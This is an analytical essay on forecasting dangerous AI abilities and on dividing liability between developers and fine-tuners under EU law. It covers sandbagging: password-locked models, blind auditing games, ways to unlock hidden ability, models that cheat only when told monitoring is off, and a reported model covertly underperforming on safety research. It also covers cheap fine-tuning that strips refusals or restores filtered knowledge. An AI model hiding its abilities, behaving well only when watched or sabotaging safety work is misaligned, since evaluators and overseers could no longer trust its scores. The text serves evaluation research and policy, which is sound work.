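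A missing ability offers little protection when the data needed to restore it are already public, as they are for most proteins. Maiwald and colleagues needed at most about $80 of computing to restore the abilities that their largest protein model, with 3 billion parameters, had lost because viral proteins were filtered out of its training data. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

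A forecast that assumes a filtered model can regain an ability only by training on the missing data may be too optimistic. Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, although the model had still never seen a viral protein. The unfiltered model improved too and stayed ahead.

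Other recent results show how much a forecast depends on the measure of resistance. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had an effect of only about 30-fold. The 7,000-fold figure measures computing power for the original training, whereas an attacker would fine-tune the existing model, so it doesn't show how many years the protection would last.

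*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning similar models with about a billion parameters needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. After document filtering, 100,000 tokens of medical text were enough. After filtering individual words, it took 230,000. Combining document filtering with suppression, which regularly pushes the model away from medical text during its original training, raised the figure to 2.09 million. That is about twenty times the amount needed after document filtering alone, but only about 0.01% of the text the model was originally trained on.

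### Does the label improve the forecast?

On this evidence, the latent or taught label adds little to a reach curve that lists data and computing separately. A missing ability is slower to arrive mostly because of the cost of the data, which the assessor can estimate directly. The label may still help with sudden drops, since the assessor can use it to decide whether to watch for a new technique or a published dataset. It might also show which of the two is more likely, but none of these studies tests this, because none compares models with equal curves.

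Researchers could train pairs of models on the same text, but include material on some harmless skill for only one model in each pair. They would then suppress the skill in that model until restoring it takes as much data and as much computing as teaching it to the other, at each of several training budgets. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) offers a starting point, because its experiments control how likely a behaviour is at the start of reinforcement learning by first fine-tuning the model towards or away from it.

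One group of forecasters would see only the curves, and another would also learn which model in each pair had read the material. Both would predict how much effort the skill will take with methods that weren't used to produce the curves. Teams that don't know which model is which would then try those methods. If the forecasters who were told which model had read the material were more accurate over many pairs, that information would be worth using to set safety margins.

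Matching the curves is the hard part, because suppression is usually much easier to undo than filtering. Researchers could shorten the wait for new methods by drawing the curves with methods from 2023 and then trying methods from 2026. O'Brien and colleagues have already published filtered, unfiltered and suppressed versions of the same model, which would be enough for a first attempt.

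## Ruling out deliberate underperformance

Every forecast starts from a measured score and relies on the model having done its best. If the model was sandbagging, the assessor underestimates its current ability and bases every later forecast on a score that is too low. So an assessor who sees a low score has to decide whether the model can't do better or is holding back.

### Two reasons to fine-tune a model before testing it

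Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could get from a model through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do by itself if something in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour.

A tester who stands in for an attacker fine-tunes the model because the attacker would. If the concern is instead the model's own behaviour, nobody will fine-tune it in deployment, so the tester fine-tunes it only to find out what it can already do.

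Suppose a company wants to use a model to maintain its servers. A tester fine-tunes a copy on 500 hacking walkthroughs, and the copy then breaks into a practice network 60% of the time. If the model already had this skill, the company would be giving a model that can hack access to its servers. If the walkthroughs taught the skill, the company's own copy can't do it, because it wasn't trained on them. The two cases are equally dangerous if an attacker can download both the weights and the walkthroughs, since the attacker could then fine-tune a copy the same way.

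### Why a higher score proves little

Fine-tuning can produce the same results whether a model was hiding an ability or lacked it. Imagine two models that each score 20% on a dangerous task. The first, a sandbagger, could score 60% but gives wrong answers on purpose. The second, a learner, is doing its best. The tester fine-tunes both on 500 worked solutions. The sandbagger stops giving deliberately wrong answers, because the training penalises them, and scores 60%. The learner picks up the method from the solutions and also scores 60%. The tester can't tell from these scores which model was hiding something.

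A model can also gain from training if it already had the ability and was willing to use it, but put its answers in the wrong format or misused a tool. In that case the ability was latent but not concealed. A gain can therefore combine the removal of concealment, the removal of harmless obstacles like these, and the teaching of new skills. To judge what the model could do by itself, the tester needs to know how much of the gain came from abilities it already had. To find out whether the model was sandbagging, the tester also has to separate concealment from harmless obstacles.

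Bayes' rule shows how weak the evidence from a gain can be. Let s be the chance, before the test, that a model is sandbagging. Let a be the share of sandbagging models that gain at least 20 points from the training, and h the share of honest models that do. After a gain of that size,

chance of sandbagging = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·h).

Suppose, using invented values, that a model has a 5% chance of sandbagging (s), and that training would produce the observed gain in 95% of sandbagging models (a) and 30% of honest ones (h). The chance that a model showing this gain was sandbagging is then about 14%. If the tester can change the training so that only 3% of honest models gain that much, the chance rises to about 63%. The tester should therefore look for training that greatly improves a sandbagging model's performance but does little for an honest one's.

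One option is to use very few examples, because a single worked solution may be enough to stop a model from holding back but is usually too little to teach a broad skill. Excess description length applies the same idea by measuring, in bits, how much a model learns from the examples.

Another is to train on tasks that don't teach the tested skill. If training on history questions raises a model's chemistry score, the training can't have taught it the chemistry. When the training and test tasks are too similar, the training may itself teach the skill. Redwood Research gives the example that even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could probably learn to behave badly whenever "2024" appears in its prompt, so training a model to do this doesn't show whether it could do so before. But if the tasks are too different, a model that underperforms only on the test tasks may never do so during training, which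 leaves the training nothing to correct. This can also happen by chance. If a tester has ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for training, a model that underperforms on only one of the ten has a 50% chance of never doing so in training.

The tester can also use weak supervision, which means training the model on answers from a less capable source. If those answers are right 30% of the time and the trained model scores 60%, it can't have gained the extra 30 points by copying them.

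Finally, the tester can give the same training to a comparison model that is known not to sandbag and has the same starting score and similar general ability. If the suspected model gains 40 points and the comparison model gains 10, about 30 points need another explanation. Such a match is hard to find for a leading model. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models would be a useful pair to practice on.

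### Models with a known hidden ability

To test whether any of this works, researchers need models with hidden abilities of a known size. Greenblatt and colleagues built them in 2024 by "password-locking" models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Since this gives no help with the problem, a model whose score jumps when the password appears must already have had the ability. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password, as an assessor would have to.

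Fine-tuning worked well with good demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject often unlocked performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

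Weak demonstrations worked less well. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a less capable model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often scored far below their results with the password. Scoring above the demonstrator is therefore good evidence that a model already had the ability, but a score that stops rising is poor evidence that the model can do no better. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, in which the testers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

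Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in criticising faulty code, provided that the locked model still succeeded sometimes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated one that almost never found a correct solution. Fine-tuning first on a few mediocre demonstrations often made reinforcement learning faster. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd et al., 2026) also uses weak demonstrations before reinforcement learning. This combination suits an assessor who wants to avoid teaching the model, because it never sees an expert's answer, but long reinforcement learning can still build new skills.

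These locks may be unrealistically easy to undo because the researchers added them late, by fine-tuning finished models. In a small experiment with artificial functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. *The Elicitation Game* made the locks harder to undo by adding circuit breaking, which took effect when the password was missing. Prompting still revealed the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning revealed it on programming tasks. The paper recommends fine-tuning whenever possible, but fine-tuning is also the method most likely to teach the model something, which complicates diagnosing sandbagging.

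### A blind test

In those experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify such models without being told. A red team built ten models, five for a practice game and five for the final. One blue team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. A model counted as a sandbagger if it scored at least ten points higher with its password than without it on at least one test.

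The rules also said that an honest model could lose at most five points on any test in the game during its preparation. Taylor and colleagues explain that nobody can reliably verify that a model has really lost an ability, so they had to assume that a weakened model might have learned to hide it.

In the practice game, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the honest models. The final game was much harder. Its two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Two of the honest models had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. The third, Yew, was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that only made it look larger.

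In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 demonstrations per test. The table gives the team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
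| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team correctly classified one of five models in the first phase and two in the second. The team's stated probabilities of sandbagging are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

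In the first phase, the blue team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. Prompts raised the honest models' scores about as much as the sandbaggers', and the team never found a principled way to tell the gains apart. Yew looked suspicious because it did worse than the team expected from a model of its apparent size. The team's trusted comparison model, Llama 3.1 8B, was a perfect honest match for Yew, but the rules didn't allow the team to work out where any model came from.

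Cedar's success is worrying because developers also rely on reading transcripts. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had an AI grader check 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from the model's dangerous capability tests. Mowshowitz doubts that models will keep stating an intention to underperform in their visible reasoning. Checking transcripts can also catch a model that makes obviously deliberate mistakes, but the blue team found no such mistakes in Cedar's transcripts.

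Asking the model isn't reliable either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Among those that had not been trained to sandbag, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three questions, Llama 3.1 8B on six, and three other models on none.

### What training added

Training made the biggest difference for Cedar. After a single demonstration of a test, its score on that test rose sharply, with the largest gains on the tests where it had been hiding the most ability. Training on a science question also raised its hacking score by 17 points, though the question can't have taught it to hack. But the honest comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems after seeing one programming example, so a gain on an unrelated task didn't prove sandbagging.

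The blue team ran out of time to train models on hacking challenges, so it trained Oak on reasoning and programming problems instead. When Oak's hacking score did not improve, the team dropped its correct suspicion that Oak was deliberately underperforming. As Redwood Research's argument about training and test tasks would predict, these problems were too different from hacking either to teach it or to undo a lock that applied only to hacking.

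After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one demonstration of a hacking challenge, and its score rose by about 35 points. Its password raised the score by only 13 points. By that measure, most of the gain from training was unrelated to concealment. One demonstration is unlikely to have taught Oak much about hacking in general, so the rest of the gain may have come from removing ordinary obstacles, such as mistakes in using tools. An assessor without the password would have seen only the 35-point gain and could have overestimated the sandbagging almost threefold.

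Demonstrations also improved honest models' scores. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on difficult science questions after one demonstration, and the blue team continued to believe it was sandbagging. In tic-tac-toe, a single demonstration brought most of the models to nearly 100%. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win or draw by copying the moves it had seen. Because one example can teach a whole task, using only a few gives little assurance that a model already had the ability, unless the tester also checks what the examples contain.

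Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect. They recommend that, in the short term, developers train models on the same kind of task as the test. They also found that training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not raise the sandbaggers' scores. Testing a helpful-only version therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging.

The game involved only ten models and one blue team, so it can't provide error rates. Both sandbaggers in the final came from the same original model, and the researchers had trained the underperformance directly into them. A model that underperforms for reasons of its own might be harder to unlock, though it might also be easier to catch if it has to reason about what it is doing.

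### Unlocking an ability without teaching

The confound would disappear if a tester could unlock a hidden ability by a method that adds no information about the task. Random noise is the simplest candidate, since random changes to a model's weights can't add any knowledge of chemistry. Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game. On average, the best score under noise was 1.09 times the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where it wasn't. The difference was too small and inconsistent to be much use.

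A more precise method changes the numbers a model computes while answering. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared these numbers when a model was answering honestly and when it was locked. The average difference gives a direction, and the model's position along it shows which state the model is in. They then set the locked model's position to the honest average at a few layers as it ran. They used the same values for every question, so the change could not supply any answers.

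In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and honest scores. A change in a random direction recovered none of it. On three of the locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap. These results are strong evidence that the locked ability was latent, because the method didn't change the weights or show the models any worked solutions.

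A change at a single layer is often enough to restore a locked ability. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, did this in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The method failed at every layer when the ability had been locked with circuit breaking. They could open those locks by replaying a recording of the model's internal response to the password, but an outside assessor wouldn't have that recording.

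Switching off parts of a model can also recover suppressed ability without adding anything. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to answer badly. They then switched off the attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text, whose connections had changed most. This recovered more of the suppressed ability than switching off the same number of random heads. When the models were answering honestly, switching off the targeted heads lowered their accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

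These targeted methods all depend on comparing a model's honest state with its sandbagging state. Researchers can produce both states in a model they locked themselves. An assessor with an unfamiliar model has only a low score and doesn't know whether the model has an honest state that would score higher. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how locks work than about how well an assessor could find them.

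Some multiple-choice results can expose hidden knowledge without any intervention. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from clinical tests for exaggerated memory problems. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and has about a one in a thousand chance of getting 12 or fewer. A person who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But when researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A score at chance therefore doesn't rule out hidden knowledge, although a score well below chance is good evidence of it.

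Researchers face the same confound when they test what a model is inclined to do. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for models that behave well only when they think someone is watching. None of 13 open-weight models did so reliably, so the researchers instructed some models to act that way. They then fine-tuned the models on invented documents that made them more likely to believe notices that monitoring was off. After fine-tuning, DeepSeek V3.1's rate of cheating on one set of programming tasks rose from 16% to 58% when a notice said monitoring was off, but stayed at zero when monitoring was on.

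The second condition works like a matched honest model. If the fine-tuning had simply taught DeepSeek V3.1 to cheat, cheating should have risen in both conditions. In another test, with Kimi K2.6, it did rise in both, from 39% to 100% with monitoring off and from 3% to 32% with it on. Haroen and colleagues therefore look at the difference between the conditions, which for Kimi K2.6 grew from 36 to 68 percentage points. An assessor of dangerous abilities could make the same subtraction if there is a condition in which the model has no reason to hold back.

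### The model as its own actor

Supporters of the reach-only view can reasonably reply that the definition of reach doesn't require the actor to be human. The assessor can treat the model itself as an actor, with a training budget of zero and the tools, time and number of attempts it will have in deployment. Its reach is then the best it could do if it tried, with its weights as they are. This includes latent abilities that it can use without retraining, but not abilities that it would have to be taught. On this account, "latent" describes one point on the reach curve, so the assessor doesn't need a separate concept.

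This treatment also covers cases where the label "latent" or "taught" would mislead on its own. A model that works as an agent may have access to data and computers it could use to fine-tune a copy of itself. An ability it could add with little training may then be almost as dangerous as one it already has. Conversely, a latent hacking ability matters less in a model that can't run programs or reach a network.

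The reply works as a definition, but the assessor still needs to separate latent from taught abilities to measure that point. If an attacker has $200 to spend on fine-tuning, a tester can spend the same amount and record the score. For a model acting by itself, the score without training is in doubt because the model may be underperforming deliberately. The tester therefore has to train the model to find out what it could do untrained, and then subtract whatever the training taught.

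The tester can skip the subtraction and treat the trained score as an upper limit, which is close to what Taylor and colleagues recommend. This is a cautious approach if the training removes any sandbagging, but some harmless models will look dangerous, like the server model that learned to hack only from the tester's walkthroughs. An overestimate of 10 points, like Baobab's gain in science, may be acceptable, but one as large as those in tic-tac-toe would make the test useless.

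### What a reach figure leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of reach would not show whether a model had deliberately underperformed. Suppose two models could each score 40% on a dangerous task without further training, and the danger threshold is 50%. The candid model scored 40% in the ordinary test, while the sandbagger scored 10% until the tester gave it one demonstration. An attacker could get the same result from either model with almost the same effort, so the two pose about the same misuse risk on this task.

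However, the sandbagger's other scores are now in doubt. Suppose it scored low on 20 other tests. If the assessor had put the chance that each score was falsely low at 1%, they would have expected 0.2 false scores. If discovering the sandbagging raises that chance to 50%, they should expect 10. The assessor may have to repeat every test after training the model on that test's kind of task, since Oak's lock on hacking survived training on other tasks. Tests of the model's behaviour are also in doubt, because a model that lowers its scores to appear safe may behave well only for the same reason.

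A supporter of the reach-only view can say that the assessor should report wider margins of error for the other 20 scores. The assessor should do so, but the reason is that the model concealed an ability, and the 40% figure doesn't record that concealment.

Deliberate concealment is also evidence of scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developers did not intend. In misuse, the attacker supplies the motive, and the threat model describes it. When the model itself is the actor, the risk depends on its inclinations as well as its abilities, and reach covers only the abilities.

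The strength of that evidence depends on why the model held back. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report gives two broad reasons. A model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, or it might have a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing monitoring. Taylor and colleagues add that developers could cause sandbagging by accident, through a failed attempt to remove a dangerous ability, and that a malicious developer could train a model to fail its tests. In those cases the model's scores are just as unreliable, even though it may not be scheming.

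A model can't hide an ability it doesn't have, so good evidence that training taught the ability is also good evidence that the model wasn't hiding it. Evidence that the ability was latent doesn't settle whether the model hid it, because the ability may simply have gone unused. The question already arises for GPT-6 Astra, which covertly underperformed on safety research tasks, according to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz finds this alarming even if the model is not directly dangerous, because a misaligned AI that sabotaged safety research could make sure its successor was misaligned too.

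## Dividing responsibility between developers and fine-tuners

Suppose a model passes its developer's tests, another company fine-tunes it, and someone then uses the new version to help build a weapon. That person is to blame in any case, but regulators and courts still have to decide whether the developer, the fine-tuner, or both should have prevented it.

### The argument from latency

One argument is that companies should be responsible for the dangers they create. The developer would then be responsible for latent abilities, which were already in the weights at release, and the fine-tuner for taught abilities, which came from its data.

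Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model, and two farming companies fine-tune copies of it. Greenfield trains its copy on 500 customer conversations about crops, which unintentionally weakens the model's refusal training, and the copy will now explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Hillside trains its copy on 20,000 pages of its own laboratory records, and the copy learns a technique for growing the pathogen. That technique was not in the original training data. It seems unfair to blame Greenfield for knowledge the developer put in the model, or to blame the developer for what was in Hillside's records.

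But the cases also differ in what the developer could have known and done, and those differences might explain the intuition just as well.

### Who caused it

Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened but for somebody's action. In both farming cases, the harm depended on both the developer and the fine-tuner. The fine-tuner needed the developer's model to start from, and that model would have refused or lacked knowledge of the technique if it had not been fine-tuned.

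Comparing how much each side contributed doesn't help much, because by that measure the developer would be the main contributor to almost everything anyone taught its model. Hillside's records, for example, would have been useless to a model that couldn't read or follow a scientific argument, and the developer's training supplied both abilities.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg suggest a more practical test. Someone keeps a copy of the unmodified model and checks whether it produces the same harmful output. If it doesn't do so with statistical significance, only the company that modified the model is liable. If it does, the original provider is liable. If both contributed, a victim may be able to claim the full damages from either.

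This test measures what the model does by default, not what knowledge is latent in it. Greenfield's original model refuses, so the developer is not liable under the test, even though the knowledge was in the model's weights. If the tester first spends $5 on removing the refusals, the original model gives the same answer as Greenfield's modified one, and the developer is liable. The result therefore depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the knowledge. It would be fair to try about as hard as the developer should have expected other people to.

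### What the developer could foresee

That suggests asking whether the developer could foresee that the ability was cheap to reach. In many cases this gives the same answer as the argument from latency, but not in all of them:

| How the ability appeared | Who answers, judged by latency | Could the developer foresee that it was cheap to reach? |
|---|---|---|
| A well-known method removes refusals for $200 | Developer | Yes |
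| Someone discovers an obscure technique three years after release | Developer | Probably not |
| A public dataset teaches the ability for $200 | Fine-tuner | Yes |
| A company uses secret records that nobody else knew about | Fine-tuner | No |

When foreseeability and the distinction between latent and taught abilities give different answers about responsibility, foreseeability seems the better guide. A developer who publishes weights knowing that a $200 download will make them dangerous has been careless, even though the dangerous ability is taught. A developer who tested thoroughly but missed a latent ability, because nobody had yet invented the technique that elicits it, has not been careless. The two tests often agree because latent abilities tend to be cheap to elicit and a developer knows its own training data better than it knows anyone else's.

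A recent amendment to the European Union's AI Act follows similar reasoning. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans certain AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to generate such images. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, add that providers may still develop the underlying technical ability. Liability therefore depends on what people can readily get from the system. The ban doesn't cover weapons, but a legislature could write a rule about them in the same terms.

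A developer who never tests its model foresees very little, so a foreseeability standard has to depend on what a competent developer would have found. That amounts to a duty to test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or optimise them directly for harm, so OpenAI could hardly claim to be surprised if someone did. But it had less reason to foresee that an attempt would succeed, because its tests suggested that such fine-tuning would not push the models past the company's thresholds.

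### Who could have prevented it

Responsibility could also depend on who controls the outcome. A common principle in the economics of law gives the duty to whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg use this principle to defend duties on the developers of general-purpose models, because one company can act at the source instead of a thousand acting downstream.

How much control a developer has over fine-tuning depends on how it releases the model. If customers fine-tune the model through the developer's own service, the developer can inspect their data, test the resulting model and switch it off. After publishing the weights, the developer can do none of this, as OpenAI acknowledges for gpt-oss. An open-weight developer therefore has to take its precautions before release. Its lack of control doesn't excuse it, since it chose to give that control up.

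The origin of the ability matters a little here. The developer could have filtered the pathogen texts out of the training data, which might have prevented Greenfield's accident. But it never had Hillside's records, so its only protection against Hillside was to withhold the weights or restrict fine-tuning. A court deciding what the developer should have done differently therefore needs to know roughly where the ability came from and what the precaution would have achieved. Filtering achieves little if anyone can cheaply restore the lost ability with public data, as they could with the filtered protein models.

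Foreseeability and control have the advantage that both can apply to more than one company. Greenfield should have checked whether its copy still refused dangerous requests, and the developer should have known how easily fine-tuning removes refusals. Neither company's failure excuses the other's. The argument from latency assigns responsibility based on who supplied the ability, so it tends to pick one company even where both were careless.

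### The European Commission's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. The provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also test it for severe dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

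The Act doesn't specify when a downstream modifier, someone who changes a model that another party provided, becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. If the modifier can't be expected to know that figure and can't estimate it, a fixed figure replaces it:

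| Original training compute | Line for the modification |
|---|---|
| Known to be C operations | C/3 |
| Unknown, model has systemic risk | a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Unknown, any other general-purpose model | a third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²² |

The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more computation. A fixed threshold would include small changes to large models and exclude large changes to small ones.

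The European Commission justifies the rule partly by arguing that when someone modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the risk will change, so the modifier should take over the duty to assess it. The Commission also expects such a large modification to use a lot of data. This reason is weaker, because reinforcement learning can use a lot of computing while giving the model very little information.

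A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties.

The guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. It is also unclear how strictly the Commission will apply the fraction. The Commission calls it "indicative" in the guidelines, which leaves room to treat a small but dangerous change as significant. But in its online summary, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more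 than a third of the original compute.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The recitals of the 2026 amendment propose no change to the one-third criterion. The amendment specifies how the original provider of an AI system must help a company that turns it into a "high-risk" one, for example by disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. Those provisions cover finished systems, such as recruitment software, rather than the general-purpose models underneath them.

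### Where the line falls

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵. A fine-tune that uses 10²¹ operations falls short by a factor of 10,000, even if it unlocks a severely dangerous capability. If the original model's training compute were unknown, the fine-tune would still fall short by a factor of about 3,300.

OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so the one-third line is at 700,000 hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, reaching it would cost $1.4 million. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a seven-figure computing budget, which could put them on either side of the line. A budget of $1 million would buy only 500,000 hours, while $3 million would buy 1.5 million, more than twice what they need. This assumes that an hour of fine-tuning involves as many operations as an hour of the original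 training. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently, which would make the line more expensive to reach.

Yet an attacker can make a big difference while staying far below the line. Removing refusals accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology, and if that costs $200, it takes 100 chip-hours, one seven-thousandth of the line. The rule can also only influence companies that release what they make. A criminal who keeps the retrained model private doesn't put it on the market and so isn't a provider, however much he spends.

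Oddly, the fallback figures mean that a developer could make the line easier for its customers to cross by withholding how much compute it used in training. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100 during training, gpt-oss took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If OpenAI had kept this secret and nobody could estimate it, the line would be about 30 times lower, at 3.3 × 10²² operations, or about 23,000 H100 hours and $46,000.

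### Compute as a proxy, and a gap below the line

Hacker and Holweg, who worked mainly from the Commission's consultation draft, accept the one-third figure as a clear starting point but not as a sufficient test. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in broad and unexpected ways. Other changes, such as connecting a model to a collection of documents, involve no training, so the figure cannot account for them.

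The rule can also err in the opposite direction. A company that uses half the original compute on reinforcement learning would become a provider even if the training only made the model more reliable at mathematics it could already do, while a company that spends $50 teaching a model the missing step of a dangerous procedure would not. Compute therefore doesn't track how much the model learned or how much more dangerous it became.

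The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines identify who is responsible for a modification too small to make the modifier a new provider. This implies that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make. But modifiers have no duty to tell the original provider what they changed, so it may be unable to update its documents. Orrick advises providers to solve this by contract, with reporting duties, audit rights, and compensation if a customer's breach leads to a fine. This is difficult for open-weight developers because, to keep the Act's open-source exemptions, they have to let people use, modify and share the model freely, apart from proportionate safety restrictions.

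### The Oxford paper's alternative

Hacker and Holweg consider treating every fine-tune as significant unless the modifier proves through testing that the risk hasn't changed. They think this fits the purpose of the Act but would be too burdensome for small companies. Their proposal, "compute and consequence scanning", keeps the one-third compute threshold and adds a second way to become a provider. The modifier assesses what could go wrong because of the change. If this reveals a major new or increased risk, the modifier counts as a provider however little compute it used.

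The scan comes from an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis, which ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and easy to notice they are. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally pass the scan, but connecting it to a nuclear oversight agency's files would not. A modifier's duties also depend on the kind of risk. The systemic-risk duties apply only if the change affects systemic risk, while a significant change in any other risk the Act covers brings only the ordinary duties.

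Under this test, someone who changes a model's weights to disable its refusals would typically become a provider. The 10²¹-operation fine-tune that unlocks a severely dangerous ability would count, even though it is 10,000 times smaller than the Commission's threshold. The argument from latency implies the opposite, since the ability came from the developer. Hacker and Holweg's answer is more sensible, because the person who disabled the refusals made the model more dangerous to everyone who then uses it. The developer may still have been careless to rely on a protection that was so easy to remove.

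The test works less well for accidents. Greenfield believes it is teaching a model about crops, so it might scan the likely consequences and find no major risk. Hacker and Holweg stress that small datasets can have unexpected effects, which Greenfield couldn't list in advance. To find them, it would have to run at least a few dangerous-capability tests on its copy.

The paper also deals with compensation. EU countries have until December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers software and allows claims for death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want courts to decide who meets this condition with the same test they use to decide who becomes a provider under the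 AI Act.

A new manufacturer isn't liable if the defect lies outside the part it changed, so the latent–taught distinction could matter in court. A fine-tuner facing a claim would want to show that the original model already had the dangerous ability, and might use a measure such as excess description length as evidence. But this defence would succeed only if the court regarded the knowledge as the defect. If the court decided that the defect was the missing refusal, Greenfield would be liable for removing it, wherever the knowledge came from.

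### A start-up in the middle

In a note to its review of the gpt-oss tests, METR describes a case that OpenAI's threat model left out. A biology start-up retrains the model heavily and releases the new weights for others to build on. The start-up may have no bad intentions and may have more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined.

Suppose, to invent some details, that the start-up spends 300,000 chip-hours training gpt-oss on years of unpublished experiments to help design vaccines. It publishes the trained model. An amateur then removes the model's refusals for $200 and uses it to make a pathogen more dangerous.

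Whether the ability was latent depends on which model one starts from. The start-up taught it to gpt-oss, so it was already latent in the model the amateur downloaded. An investigator would have to compare all three versions to find out that the start-up added it. If the retraining had mostly improved an ability gpt-oss already had, OpenAI would be responsible instead under the argument from latency, even though the start-up would have made the same choices and the amateur would have done the same damage.

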